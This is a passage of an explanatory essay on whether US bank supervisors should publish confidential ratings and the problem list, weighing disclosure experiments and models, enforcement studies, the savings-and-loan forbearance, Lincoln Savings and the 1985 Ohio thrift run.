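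The experiment had four versions. Under a weak outlook, the bank's return was equally likely to be any multiple of 50 from 0 to 500, so it averaged 250. Under a strong outlook, it ranged from 300 to 800 and averaged 550. Students always knew the outlook. In two versions they also learned the actual return before deciding, as they would if a regulator published the bank's condition.

When students didn't know the return, they withdrew early 95 percent of the time under the weak outlook and 30 percent under the strong one. The table shows what they did when they knew the return.

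| Outlook | Return if both wait | Students who withdrew early |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 to 200 | 97% |
| Weak | 250 to 350 | 86% |
| Weak | 400 to 500 | 38% |
| Strong | 300 to 400 | 77% |
| Strong | 450 to 500 | 31% |
| Strong | 550 to 800 | 14% |

Since every return was equally likely, these figures imply that disclosure cut early withdrawals from 95 to about 78 percent under the weak outlook and raised them from 30 to about 34 percent under the strong one. Chakravarty and colleagues report that both differences were statistically significant. Disclosure reduced withdrawals under the weak outlook by revealing the few good banks, and increased them under the strong outlook by exposing the few bad banks that had been hidden among good ones.

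The result for the strong outlook is less convincing if the aim is to prevent bank failures. One early withdrawal was enough to destroy a bank, so a second did no further damage. Disclosure concentrated withdrawals at the weaker banks, where both students often withdrew. If students were paired at random, the reported withdrawal rates imply that about half the banks would collapse under the strong outlook whether or not students knew the return. Under the weak outlook, disclosure would reduce collapses from nearly 100 percent of banks to about 89 percent. The experiment therefore supports disclosure in bad times more clearly than secrecy in good times.

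Chakravarty and colleagues also checked whether disappointment made students more likely to withdraw. A return of 450 was good news under the weak outlook and bad news under the strong one. Students who received it as bad news put the chance that their partner would withdraw at 42 percent, compared with 28 percent for those who received it as good news. The two groups' own withdrawal rates did not differ significantly. Depositors may therefore worry more about how others will react to a disappointing rating than about the rating itself. If so, a regulator might calm them by giving them reason to think that others will stay.

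Real depositors differ from these students in important ways. The students had no deposit insurance, took home only €12 to €18 on average, and received perfectly accurate information about their bank, which real ratings do not provide. The experiment also compared full disclosure with none, so it did not test naming only the worst banks.

### Who pays if depositors run

Disclosure is less dangerous if the government can protect the banks it names. In Faria-e-Castro and colleagues' model, disclosing nothing avoids runs but may stop strong banks from borrowing.

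Suppose a bank can borrow $100 to invest in a project that has an even chance of returning $250 or nothing. The average return is $125, so the project is worthwhile. If the project fails, a strong bank can repay the loan from its other assets, but a weak bank cannot. If half of all banks are strong, lenders are repaid 75 percent of the time, so they have to ask for $133 to break even. A strong bank would always have to repay the full $133, which is more than the average return, so it does not borrow. If 60 percent of banks were strong, lenders would be repaid 80 percent of the time and could ask for $125, which a strong bank would be just willing to pay.

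Economists call this a lemons problem, after George Akerlof's analysis of how hidden defects can ruin a market for used cars. If 50 of 100 banks were strong, the government could solve the problem by naming 17 of the weak ones. About 60 percent of the other 83 would then be strong, enough for lending to resume. But depositors would run on the 17 named banks.

A government that can guarantee the deposits of the named banks gets the benefit of disclosure without the runs. If it cannot afford the guarantee, it may do better to stay silent, even though good projects go unfunded. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues prove that, other things equal, a government with stronger finances should disclose more. They suggest this helps explain why the United States published the results of its 2009 stress tests while European authorities kept theirs private. Zeng and Shapiro (2020), in *Stress Testing and Bank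 Lending*, similarly find that stress tests in their model become less informative when banks have more difficulty raising new capital. They write that ordinary bank examinations have similar properties.

Secrecy can also cost a government with weak finances more than disclosure would. If it keeps quiet to avoid runs, it may have to subsidize loans to get banks lending again. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues construct an example in which such a government spends more on average than one with stronger finances for this reason. The example assumes that the government strongly dislikes risk and does not know how many weak banks a test will uncover.

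Deposit insurance already protects many American banks in this way. The model implies that naming a bank like United Fidelity, whose deposits were nearly all insured, is much safer than naming one like Silicon Valley Bank.

#### What disclosure reveals about the regulator

The public may not know how much a government is able or willing to spend on rescues. In *Information Management in Banking Crises*, Shapiro and Skeie (2013) study a regulator that deals with two banks in turn and alone knows how costly a rescue would be. Depositors at the second bank may run if they think the regulator is short of money, but the bank's owners may take more risk if they think it has plenty. A regulator with plenty of money may therefore leave a bad bank alone to look tough and discourage risk-taking, while one with little money may rescue a bad bank to reassure depositors.

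Shapiro and Skeie find that, in equilibrium, regulators with plenty of money and regulators with little both run stress tests when depositors are pessimistic enough, so the decision to test doesn't reveal a regulator's resources. If only well-funded regulators ran tests, announcing one would create a similar problem, because it would reveal that rescues were likely and the second bank could take more risk.

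How pessimistic depositors must be before they run depends on how much they could lose. Suppose a deposit earns 2 percent, there is a 20 percent chance of a downturn, and a bad bank would repay only half of its deposits in a downturn. Without insurance, depositors will stay only if they think there is at least an 81 percent chance that their bank is good. Below that level, the regulator has to put money even into good banks to prevent runs, and a test saves it that expense. Above it, a regulator short of money would rather not test, because a bad result would force it to rescue a bank whose depositors would otherwise have stayed.

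The two models therefore differ on what a poor government should do in a crisis: it tests its banks in Shapiro and Skeie's model but may keep quiet in the model of Faria-e-Castro and colleagues. The difference comes from what a rescue costs. In Shapiro and Skeie's model, even a regulator short of money would rather pay for a rescue than allow a run. In the other model, the cost to the economy rises steeply as the government raises more money, so the government may be unable to protect every bank it exposes.

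### Whether banks can respond to disclosure

Bank managers may take less risk if they know the public will see it. Cordella and Levy Yeyati, in *Public Disclosure and Bank Failures*, show that disclosure makes banking crises less likely when managers fully control how risky their loans are. But disclosure can make banks more fragile when the risk comes mainly from outside events, because informed depositors demand higher interest as the risk rises and the bank can do little to reduce that risk.

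A hypothetical bank has $100 million of deposits and $5 million of capital. After the regulator publishes its rating, depositors demand another 2 percentage points of interest, or $2 million a year. If the bank can sell its riskiest loans, it has a strong reason to do so to avoid the extra interest. If a fall in local property prices has already damaged the loans, the extra interest could use up the bank's capital in two and a half years.

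A problem list is probably closer to the second case, because most failing banks join it only after they have made the loans that will ruin them. Publication could do more good earlier, while the bank is growing quickly. Even if banks are listed late, managers might be more careful years beforehand because they want to stay off the list.

Managers may also respond by imitating the banks that examiners judge sound. Dogra and Rhee (2017), in *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, assume that a regulator can tell sound banks from bad ones in a familiar line of business but not in an unfamiliar one. Publishing the results helps sound banks in the familiar line to borrow, so more banks enter it. If that line later does badly, many banks suffer at once.

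In Dogra and Rhee's model, a regulator never does harm by publishing its results after banks have chosen their investments. But if it can commit to a policy before they choose, it should promise to publish when there are very few or very many bad banks, and to keep the results secret in between. When there are few bad banks, one that the regulator does not recognize is probably sound but unusual, and investors will willingly fund it. The case for publishing when bad banks are few contradicts the advice to keep quiet in good times.

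Investors can also correct some of the regulator's mistakes, which affects how many banks it should name. In *Market Information in Banking Supervision* (Ding, Guembel and Ozanne, 2024), speculators have a reason to look for bad banks that wrongly passed a test, but not for good banks that wrongly failed one. The best test is therefore lenient and reports only broad results. This argument hardly applies to the many small banks without traded shares or bonds, since speculators have nothing to trade. Publication may also lead investors to rely on official results and do less research of their own, in which case supervisors would learn less from market prices. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) surveys this and other arguments against disclosure.

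Finally, secrecy can make runs more likely. In most of these models, depositors who know little about their own bank do not run as long as they trust the average bank. Izumi (2019), in *Opacity*, considers how long the true value of a bank's assets stays unknown. A longer period protects depositors because the bank can sell the assets before anyone learns they have lost value, much as the ten banks could share a loss before they knew which of them had suffered it. But it also gives depositors more reason to join a run. In the model, a bank chooses the level of opacity that is best for society if depositors can see that level. This condition is hard to meet for confidential ratings, because depositors cannot easily judge how much a supervisor is withholding.

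## How publicity changes what banks reveal and how supervisors rate

Most economic models of disclosure treat the supervisor's information as fixed and cover only the choice of how much to release. But if American agencies published their problem list, bankers and examiners would probably behave differently, and different banks might appear on it than on today's confidential list.

### Why a bank might hide its losses

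Examiners read loan files and monitor a bank's figures, but they also depend on what its managers tell them. Prescott (2008) argues in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* that publishing examination results makes this information harder to collect.

Suppose a bank discovers losses on its loans. If it reports them, the supervisor imposes restrictions that cost the bank $3 million. If the supervisor also publishes the bad grade, customers and investors react, which costs the bank another $10 million. If the bank hides the losses instead, examiners catch it one time in five and fine it $30 million, so hiding costs $6 million on average.

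| Cost to the bank ($ million) | Grade stays secret | Supervisor publishes the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Report the losses | 3 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Hide the losses | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |
| Cheaper choice | Report | Hide |

To get honest reports while publishing grades, the supervisor has to make hiding cost more than $13 million on average. If the fine stays at $30 million, the chance of catching the bank has to rise from 20 percent to above 43 percent (13 ÷ 30). That would take more examiners or longer visits.

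The table probably overstates the incentive to hide losses a little. When examiners catch a bank, its true grade would presumably come out too, adding $10 million to the $30 million fine. Hiding would then cost $8 million on average. The bank in the example would still hide its losses, but the chance of detection would have to rise only to about a third to deter it.

Healthy banks have nothing to hide, so publication discourages honesty at troubled banks, where the supervisor needs it most. Prescott and Slivinski compare the supervisor to a television detective who protects an informant's name so that the informant keeps talking.

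Hamid Mehran, a financial economist, and Chester Spatt, a finance professor, reply on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that banks have reasons to mislead examiners even when grades are secret. They propose publishing the grades and raising the penalties for lying. They also object that Prescott's model leaves out any benefit from market discipline.

In the example, the fine would have to exceed $65 million. A bank with only $40 million of capital left could not pay that, and such banks have the most to hide. Fines and bans for individual managers might work better, though a manager who expects to lose the job once the truth comes out may still risk a penalty to hide it.

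Publishing the list might also raise the cost of honest reporting by less than $10 million, because many banks rated 4 or 5 already receive public enforcement orders. The extra cost would fall mainly on banks that the list exposed before an order would have, or that would never have received an order.

### What happened when banks learned more about their own grades

In the 1990s, American supervisors began to tell banks more about their ratings. In Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public*, the economist Aaron Klein writes that opponents warned this would weaken supervision, but that a study by Feldman, Jagtiani and Schmidt found it did not.

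In 1997, regulators seem to have started telling banks their CAMELS grades for capital, assets and the other components. Klein writes that regulators did not disclose CAMELS ratings to the rated banks until then, but the title of the OCC's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System and Disclosure of Component Ratings* (1997) refers only to component ratings, which suggests that banks already knew their composite grade.

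This is weak evidence about publishing the list, because no depositor or investor saw the component grades. The bank in the example would not have faced the extra $10 million for telling the truth, so the change could not show whether publicity makes banks hide their losses. Feldman and colleagues mainly asked whether supervisors would become less willing to downgrade banks, since an examiner who has to show managers every grade might soften some to avoid an argument.

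### Why publicity could make supervisors bolder or more timid

Supervisors are often slow to downgrade a bank even in private. Supervisors told Mehran and Spatt that fear of being wrong can delay a decision for several quarters or longer. The bank's managers and senior officials at the examiner's own agency may challenge an examiner who lacks overwhelming evidence. At large banks, supervisors may warn managers of a coming downgrade more than once before issuing it.

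An examiner can make two mistakes: downgrading a sound bank or missing a problem at a weak one. The more the examiner fears the first mistake, the more certain the examiner will want to be before downgrading. The required level of certainty is:

cost of a wrong downgrade ÷ (cost of a wrong downgrade + cost of a missed problem)

Publicity could raise both costs. These invented figures show how the result depends on which cost rises more:

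| Situation | Cost of a wrong downgrade | Cost of a missed problem | Certainty needed to downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret grades | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Public grades, critics focus on missed problems | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Public grades, critics focus on wrong downgrades | 8 | 4 | 67% |

An examiner who is 55 percent sure that a bank is in trouble would downgrade it in the first two situations but not in the third.

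In The Hill's *Why regulators’ confidential bank ratings should not be public information*, former FDIC chairman Isaac argues that if ratings were public, examiners would rate banks, especially large ones, better than their instincts suggested because a public rating could do so much damage. Isaac would rather publish the facts behind a rating, including any enforcement actions, than the rating itself.

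Isaac's argument is plausible for large banks. When a large bank fails, an official review often reveals its grades, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank, so supervisors already risk embarrassment for missing a problem. A mistaken downgrade usually stays secret, but publication would expose it, and if the bank then failed in a run, its owners could blame the supervisor.

### Enforcement before and after the 1989 law

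The disclosure laws of 1989 and 1990 let researchers study how publicity affects supervisors. The main study, *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022), compared formal enforcement orders from before and after the laws took effect. It found that regulators then issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on information the public could see.

#### How the researchers found secret orders

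Kleymenova and Tomy first had to find orders that regulators had issued in secret. They made several freedom of information requests without success (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019, an earlier draft titled *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*), so they used the notices that regulators publish when they lift an order. These notices became public in 1989 and give the bank's name and the date of the original order, so a notice from 1990 could reveal a secret order from 1987.

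This method misses any order that regulators issued and lifted before August 1989. The draft reduces this problem by going back only four years before the law, because regulators typically took two to four years to lift an order. It would still miss an order that lasted from late 1985 to late 1988. The researchers later added some orders from 1983 and 1984 that they collected by hand from the National Archives, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*. They compared the secret orders with public ones from 1989 to 1997.

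#### More orders, and sooner

The 2019 draft estimates that regulators became five times as likely to issue an order once orders were public. The true increase was probably smaller, because some of the earlier orders are missing. A wave of bank failures would also have led to more orders, even if the orders had stayed secret. In an earlier version of *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2021) checked whether the savings-and-loan crisis or competition from savings institutions could explain their results, which held.

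Comparing counties gives better evidence that publicity mattered. Chicago Booth reports that, compared with the secret period, regulators became 40 percent more likely to act in counties with higher news circulation than elsewhere, and acted 31 percent faster. Missing orders and a national crisis should affect both kinds of county, so they do not easily explain this difference. But Kleymenova and Tomy measured circulation by the number of newspapers relative to a county's population. Rural counties may score highly on that measure, and their banks may have differed in other ways.

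#### Greater reliance on public information

Kleymenova and Tomy also examined which banks received orders. For each measure in the table, they compared a bank at the 75th percentile, higher than three-quarters of banks, with one at the 25th percentile. A figure of 2 would mean the first bank was twice as likely as the second to receive an order.

| Measure | Secret orders | Public orders |
|---|---|---|
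| Nonperforming assets, 2019 draft | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Nonperforming assets, later version | 1.48 | 1.75 |
| Capital, 2019 draft | about 1 | 0.55 |
| Profitability, 2019 draft | about 1 | 0.76 |

While orders were secret, a bank's capital and profits made little difference to its chance of receiving one. Once orders were public, regulators were much more likely to act against banks whose published accounts already looked weak.

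Regulators may have preferred cases they could easily justify to outsiders. They may also have left more monitoring to investors and depositors, and collected less private information themselves. Or banks may have become less candid, as Prescott predicts, so regulators had less private information to use. The study cannot separate these explanations.

Publicity may not explain all of the change. Prescott and Slivinski note that a 1991 law required supervisors to act when a bank's capital fell below certain levels. That would have tied orders more closely to capital even if the orders had not been public.

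If publicity was the main reason ratings came to rely more on public accounts, the case for publishing the problem list is weaker, because outsiders learn less from such ratings.

The orders also became harder to read. Chicago Booth reports that they grew 46 percent longer, contained more boilerplate and required another 5.5 years of education to understand. Kleymenova and Tomy take this as a sign that regulators were protecting their reputations.

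#### Deposits, capital and failures

In Kleymenova and Tomy's 2019 draft, total deposits at banks with public orders fell by 3.2 to 7 percent relative to banks with secret orders. Uninsured deposits fell especially sharply, and the total decline was larger when the press covered the order. Jordan and colleagues found a smaller decline of 1.7 percent, over a single quarter and without a comparison group. Kleymenova and Tomy's comparison with secret orders helps separate the effect of publicity from the effect of a bank's underlying problems.

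The draft also finds that banks with public orders improved their capital ratios by about 0.4 percentage points more than banks with secret orders. A bank's capital ratio can rise because the bank shrinks, even if its owners invest no more money. For example, a bank with $6 million of capital and $100 million of assets has a capital ratio of 6 percent. If depositors withdraw $5 million and the bank pays them in cash, its assets fall to $95 million and the ratio rises to 6.3 percent. Asset quality also improved, which is harder to explain by shrinking alone.

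Despite these improvements, banks with public orders were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks with secret ones, and they failed nearly nine months earlier. If 20 of every 100 banks with secret orders failed, for example, 27 to 29 of every 100 with public orders would fail.

Chicago Booth attributes the failures to depositors withdrawing their money. That may be part of the explanation, but regulators decide when to close a bank and may have acted sooner because the public was watching. They also seem to have chosen weaker banks for orders. In the draft, an order strongly predicted failure after 1989, whereas before then failing banks had been less likely to receive one.

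The researchers identified secret orders from later notices lifting them, which could also exaggerate the difference. A bank that received a secret order in 1987 and failed in 1988 would have had no such notice, so the early sample probably contains too many survivors. The study therefore does not show how many banks failed because of publicity.

Regulators appear to have issued more formal orders after 1989, even though every order then carried a risk of withdrawals and criticism. This is good evidence against the claim that publicity makes supervisors too timid to act. Grades might work differently, since an examiner can avoid a public dispute by giving a doubtful bank a 3 instead of a 4.

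### The case for making supervisors accountable

Karen Petrou, a financial policy consultant who has worked as an expert witness in cases about troubled and failed banks, thinks supervisors are usually too slow to stop bad practices. In *Make Camels Ratings Public Already*, published in American Banker, she argues that publishing ratings would expose supervisors to the kind of discipline they want markets to impose on banks.

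Petrou's first example is Superior, a large savings institution that failed in 2001. Petrou argues that outsiders might have noticed its problems earlier if the Office of Thrift Supervision, which then supervised savings institutions, had been forced to publish Superior's grade. Petrou also argues that "widespread ridicule" would have forced the agency to intervene if it had been required to disclose its views of Washington Mutual and the mortgage lender Countrywide in 2007. Petrou would publish only the composite grade and keep the examination report secret.

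This works only if outsiders can recognize an inaccurate grade. Outsiders could have used Silicon Valley Bank's public reports to question its grade of 2. But if investors and supervisors both underestimate the risks of a boom, investors will not ridicule supervisors for grades that are too generous.

Published grades could still help outsiders find mistakes later. Richard Carnell, a law professor and former Treasury official, argued in the early 2000s that publication would encourage constructive criticism of how supervisors measure risk, Nader reports in *The Secret World of Banking*. Beyhaghi and colleagues needed confidential data to find that some examiners are consistently harsher than others. If grades were public, any researcher could run similar tests.

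Klein likewise argues that regulators would grade more consistently if they had to defend their grades publicly. Klein served on a Treasury committee that considered which banks should receive government capital after the 2008 crisis, and saw cases there in which regulators disagreed about whether the same bank was viable.

Another of Klein's arguments partly supports the other side. While the FDIC still published the listed banks' combined assets, outsiders could have identified any of the country's largest banks that joined the list from the jump in the total. Klein considers it unfair that only the largest banks faced this risk, and writes that the risk gave regulators different incentives for downgrading them. But if it made regulators reluctant to downgrade those banks, publishing every grade could make them reluctant to downgrade others too, as Isaac fears.

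#### The agencies' reply

When Petrou called for public grades in 2001, regulators and community bankers objected. Regulators said publicity would make it harder to talk frankly to troubled banks. Soon after, Cynthia Glassman, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, suggested letting investors see the grades. A spokesman for John Hawke, the Comptroller of the Currency, replied that the grades were an "internal tool of the regulators," according to Nader.

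This reply makes some sense. Phillips explains in *Litigating Supervisory Ratings* that the agencies created the rating system in 1979 to decide which banks needed extra attention. A supervisor might reasonably give a doubtful bank a low grade just to send in more examiners, without believing that depositors should withdraw their money.

However, ratings now do much more than guide examiners. They affect what a bank pays for deposit insurance, whether it can borrow on the best terms from the Federal Reserve, and whether its parent company can own other kinds of financial business. A bank's investors have good reason to care about these effects.

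Officials have disagreed about how much to reveal. According to the ABA Banking Journal, Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, said regulators should consider requiring large banks to disclose important examination findings. The banks could add their own explanations.

Prescott and Slivinski suggest auditing supervisors after a bank fails, which would hold them accountable without publishing grades in advance. Inspectors general already investigate some failures, and Petrou found their reports full of warning signs that supervisors had missed or ignored. But these reviews come too late to help the bank. They also cover only failed banks, so they can show that supervisors were too lenient but almost never that they were too harsh.

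### Appeals, lawsuits and lobbying

Banks already contest ratings that their customers cannot see. In 1994, Congress required the agencies to let banks appeal their ratings internally. The OCC's *National Bank Appeals Process* (1999) describes a bank that appealed its management and composite ratings, both 3s. Publication would give banks another reason to appeal.

More banks would probably also go to court. In *Builders Bank v. FDIC*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that a bank could have a real stake in its rating because the rating affects its insurance premiums. But the court did not consider assigning a rating a final decision, which a bank normally needs before it can sue. According to Phillips, a bank therefore generally has to wait until an agency uses the rating for something final, such as setting a premium or issuing an order.

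If agencies published ratings, the harm could begin at once, and banks would have a stronger argument for an immediate hearing. It is unclear whether courts would accept that argument. An agency might delay publication until an appeal was over, but the rating could then be out of date before the public saw it.

The threat of a lawsuit would also encourage supervisors to rely on evidence that is easy to defend. An examiner can show a judge that a quarter of a bank's loans are in default, but it is harder to prove that its chief executive does not understand the risks.

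Banks also lobby to change how supervisors rate them. *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* (Hill, 2026) reports that in August 2026 banks were urging regulators to set stricter limits on downgrades and perhaps abolish the management grade. According to Morgan Lewis, critics said the proposed revision's focus on material financial risk could replace examiners' judgment about the future with a measure that shows problems late. If grades were public, banks would gain even more from rules that made downgrades difficult.

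Lobbying may already influence enforcement. Mehran and Spatt cite a 2019 study by Lambert that found regulators were nearly 44 percent less likely to begin enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. Public grades would make lobbying more valuable, but they would also let outsiders check whether banks that lobbied received better grades than similar banks that did not.

The banking industry has resisted disclosure before. When the FDIC proposed publishing enforcement actions in 1985, only 57 of the 768 comment letters it received supported the plan. Banks warned of runs, and the proposal stalled until Congress required disclosure four years later.

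Even if Congress required agencies to publish the problem list, supervisors could keep a weak bank off it by rating the bank 3 and negotiating a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that the public does not see. The published list would then be shorter even if banks were no safer.

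## Whether secrecy helps troubled banks recover or hides delay

Keeping a weak bank's name secret gives its managers time to raise capital and work through bad loans, or to take bigger risks with government-insured deposits. In the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators gave hundreds of insolvent firms more time, and most failed anyway at a much higher cost. But most banks on the FDIC's problem list in the 1990s recovered.

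### How thrifts became insolvent

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent most of the money as fixed-rate mortgages. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, about 4,000 thrifts with $604 billion in assets had federal deposit insurance in 1980. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated them and ran their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC).

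Suppose a thrift has $100 million of mortgages that pay 8 percent and $95 million of deposits, so its capital is $5 million. If market interest rates rise to 10 percent, the thrift has to pay depositors about 10 percent to keep them, but its borrowers still pay 8. It now receives $8 million a year and pays out about $9.5 million, before salaries and rent. Losing about $1.5 million a year, it will run out of capital in a little over three years.

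At market prices, the thrift is already insolvent. An investor who can earn 10 percent elsewhere would pay only about $80 million for the mortgages, which is $15 million less than the thrift owes. But accounting rules let the thrift record the mortgages at their original value, so its books still show $5 million of capital.

Rising interest rates hurt the whole thrift industry, which lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Its tangible capital, which leaves out assets that exist only on paper, fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982. By then, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent even by their own books.

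### How regulators kept insolvent thrifts open

A national commission later estimated that closing these thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but FSLIC had $6.3 billion. Many officials also believed that the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear once interest rates fell. The Bank Board therefore chose forbearance. Between December 1982 and September 1986, it let 445 thrifts stay open with less capital than the legal minimum, according to GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors.

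The Board had already cut the minimum from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. It also changed the accounting rules so that thrifts could report more capital. A thrift that sold $10 million of mortgages for $8 million could spread the $2 million loss over ten years and record as an asset the part it had not yet deducted.

The rules on mergers had a larger effect. If a healthy thrift took over the one in the example, it would acquire mortgages worth $80 million and deposits of $95 million. It could record the $15 million difference as "goodwill," an asset meant to represent the value of a business beyond what it owns, and write it off over as long as 40 years. Goodwill in the industry rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion in December 1983, and by then it made up two-thirds of the capital that thrifts reported under the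 Board's rules.

*Full Disclosure, Market Discipline, and Risk Taking*, by Doty, Mahaffey and Goldstein, quotes a 1982 notice in which the Board let thrifts count increases in the value of certain property as capital without having to count decreases. The Board gave "the need to maintain public confidence in the industry" as one of its reasons. It also warned thrifts that showing such figures to buyers of their securities might raise questions under the laws against fraud.

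The Board was also a weak supervisor. Its examiners earned $24,775 on average in 1984, compared with $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and the better ones often left to work for thrifts. Until 1987, examiners had no power to classify a thrift's loans by how likely borrowers were to repay them. The Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers through 1984, so it pursued only its strongest cases.

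### Gambling with insured money

The owners of an insolvent firm have nothing left to lose, so they may favor a risky investment even if it is likely to fail. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Suppose a thrift owes $100 million to insured depositors but has only $90 million of assets. It can invest those assets in a property development that has a 25 percent chance of raising their value to $120 million and a 75 percent chance of reducing it to $60 million. The table shows who gains and loses, in millions of dollars.

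| | Regulator closes the thrift now | Gamble succeeds (25%) | Gamble fails (75%) | Average result of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift's assets | 90 | 120 | 60 | 75 |
| Owners keep | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Depositors receive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insurer pays | 10 | 0 | 40 | 30 |

The gamble loses $15 million on average, but the owners still prefer it to closure because they keep any gains and the insurer pays for the losses. If the thrift had started with $120 million of assets, the owners would have had $20 million of equity. The same gamble, which adds or subtracts $30 million, would have left them with $12.5 million on average, so they would have had good reason to refuse it.

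Depositors receive $100 million in every case, so they have no reason to leave an insolvent thrift and good reason to bring it more money if it offers slightly more interest than its competitors. The thrift industry's assets nearly doubled between 1982 and 1988, from $686 billion to $1.35 trillion, although its tangible capital never exceeded 1.6 percent of assets in those years.

Interest rates did fall, as officials had hoped, and thrifts as a group made profits from 1983 to 1986. But the number of insolvent thrifts rose from 415 at the end of 1982 to 705 at the end of 1985. From 1987 to 1989 the industry lost almost $39 billion.

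Doty and colleagues, who were lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), blame secrecy for much of this. They argue that it let managers hide excessive risks and attract money that an informed public would have withheld. But they accept that depositors have little reason to watch their bank unless they have money at risk, and most thrift depositors did not. A published list of insolvent thrifts would probably have affected Congress more than depositors, and Congress could have given FSLIC the money to close them. Even then, Congress might have hesitated, since the auditors had already told it in May 1987 how many thrifts were receiving forbearance.

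### What the delay cost

The FDIC puts the total cost of the savings and loan crisis at about $160 billion. Ely reports in *Savings and Loan Crisis* that taxpayers had paid $124 billion of the direct cost by the end of 2004 and healthy thrifts and banks had paid roughly another $30 billion.

Comparing $160 billion with the $25 billion estimate for early 1983 exaggerates the cost of delay, because the larger figure includes many thrifts that were still solvent in 1983 and prices rose in the meantime. The Congressional Budget Office made a better comparison, described in the American Banker letter *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*. It studied 1,130 thrifts that the government had dealt with between 1980 and 1990 or expected to deal with in 1991. On average, they had been insolvent for 38 months before the government acted. They cost $127 billion in 1990 dollars, and the office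 estimated that they would have cost $61 billion if the government had acted as soon as each one became insolvent. By that estimate, delay accounted for $66 billion, just over half the total.

The $61 billion comes from a statistical model, because nobody knows what buyers would have paid for each thrift earlier. Critics also objected that an insolvent thrift might recover if regulators waited. The Budget Office found about 345 thrifts that had been insolvent at some time in the 1980s and were solvent and operating in 1991, but it expected 70 percent of them to fail eventually. Allowing for the survivors lowered its estimate of the cost of delay by only $1.5 billion.

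These numbers suggest that only about 100 of nearly 1,500 thrifts, or 7 percent, recovered for good, leaving aside those that merged at no cost to the government. Woodward (1993), an economist on the Republican staff of the House Budget Committee, argued that some people favor forbearance because it postpones the cost until someone else is in office.

### Lincoln Savings

People can lose money while regulators delay, as happened at Lincoln Savings and Loan in Irvine, California. By March 1986, examiners from the regional home loan bank in San Francisco had identified $135 million of losses there, partly from false profits on loans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gonzalez Rips Regulators Over Lincoln S&L*. In May 1987, the San Francisco regulators confidentially recommended that the Bank Board appoint a conservator or receiver, who would have taken control of Lincoln from its owners.

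The Board did not follow the recommendation. Its chairman, Danny Wall, barred the San Francisco office from acting against Lincoln and ordered a new examination by staff from Washington. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that five US senators had met with the regulators at Lincoln's request before Wall did this. All five had received large campaign contributions from officers and employees of Lincoln's parent company, American Continental.

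Regulators finally seized Lincoln on April 14, 1989, a day after American Continental filed for bankruptcy. The Los Angeles Times' *U. S. Takes Over Lincoln S & L* reported that Lincoln had $4.4 billion of deposits in 176,323 accounts, an average of about $25,000 each. Insurance covered up to $100,000. Reporters saw no panic at the branches that day, and one customer told the newspaper that the federal government could not run out of money. Customers withdrew nearly $70 million over two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Starts a Criminal Probe of Lincoln Savings*, but that was only 1.6 percent of deposits. In August, regulators found that Lincoln was insolvent by $631 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Regulators Take Final Steps to Seize Control of Lincoln Savings*.

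Lincoln's deposits were insured, but the American Continental bonds sold through its branches were not. About 22,000 people, most of them elderly, bought roughly $200 million of the bonds, or about $9,000 each. Many of them had savings accounts at Lincoln. After the bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times warned that the bonds might be worthless.

Regulators had suspected a problem with the company's securities before most of this delay began. In a January 1987 letter obtained by the Los Angeles Times, a thrift regulator told the SEC that American Continental might be selling securities using false and misleading information. The SEC opened an investigation, but the company kept selling bonds.

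This is the clearest case in the crisis of secrecy harming people who could have protected themselves. Customers who knew that examiners wanted to seize Lincoln would have had a strong reason not to buy its parent company's bonds. But a published problem list might not have helped in time. Some customers had bought bonds before May 1987. Officials in Washington also disagreed with the San Francisco examiners, and might have kept Lincoln off the list if they had controlled its rating. A rule against selling a parent company's uninsured bonds in a thrift's branches would have protected these customers without naming any troubled thrift.

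Some of the confidential findings became public anyway. The chronology of the San Francisco findings came out at a congressional hearing in January 1989, three months before the seizure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal S&L Regulators Leaked Secret Lincoln Data, Memo Says*, a lawyer for American Continental also complained that Bank Board staff had leaked information and hurt Lincoln's business. Lincoln nevertheless had billions of dollars in deposits when regulators arrived.

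### The 1985 run in Ohio

Depositors can also run when no regulator has published a list. In 1980, 590 thrifts in Ohio and four other states had insurance from state-sponsored programs instead of the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation. In March 1985, ESM, a Florida securities dealer, collapsed. When depositors learned that Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati would lose heavily as a result, they rushed to withdraw their money.

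Home State's expected losses were more than its private insurance fund could pay. Other Ohio thrifts belonged to the same fund, so their customers started to withdraw money too, even from thrifts that had no dealings with ESM. On March 15, Governor Richard Celeste temporarily closed about 70 thrifts to stop the run.

Secrecy did not protect Ohio's sound thrifts, because customers could not tell which ones were sound and no longer trusted the insurer. A credible public assessment might have helped those thrifts, as it seems to have helped the banks that were among the first to reopen in March 1933. But reliable insurance probably mattered more than reliable information. Across the country, 705 federally insured thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1985, yet the federally insured industry grew by 9 percent that year. All five state insurance programs eventually collapsed or closed.

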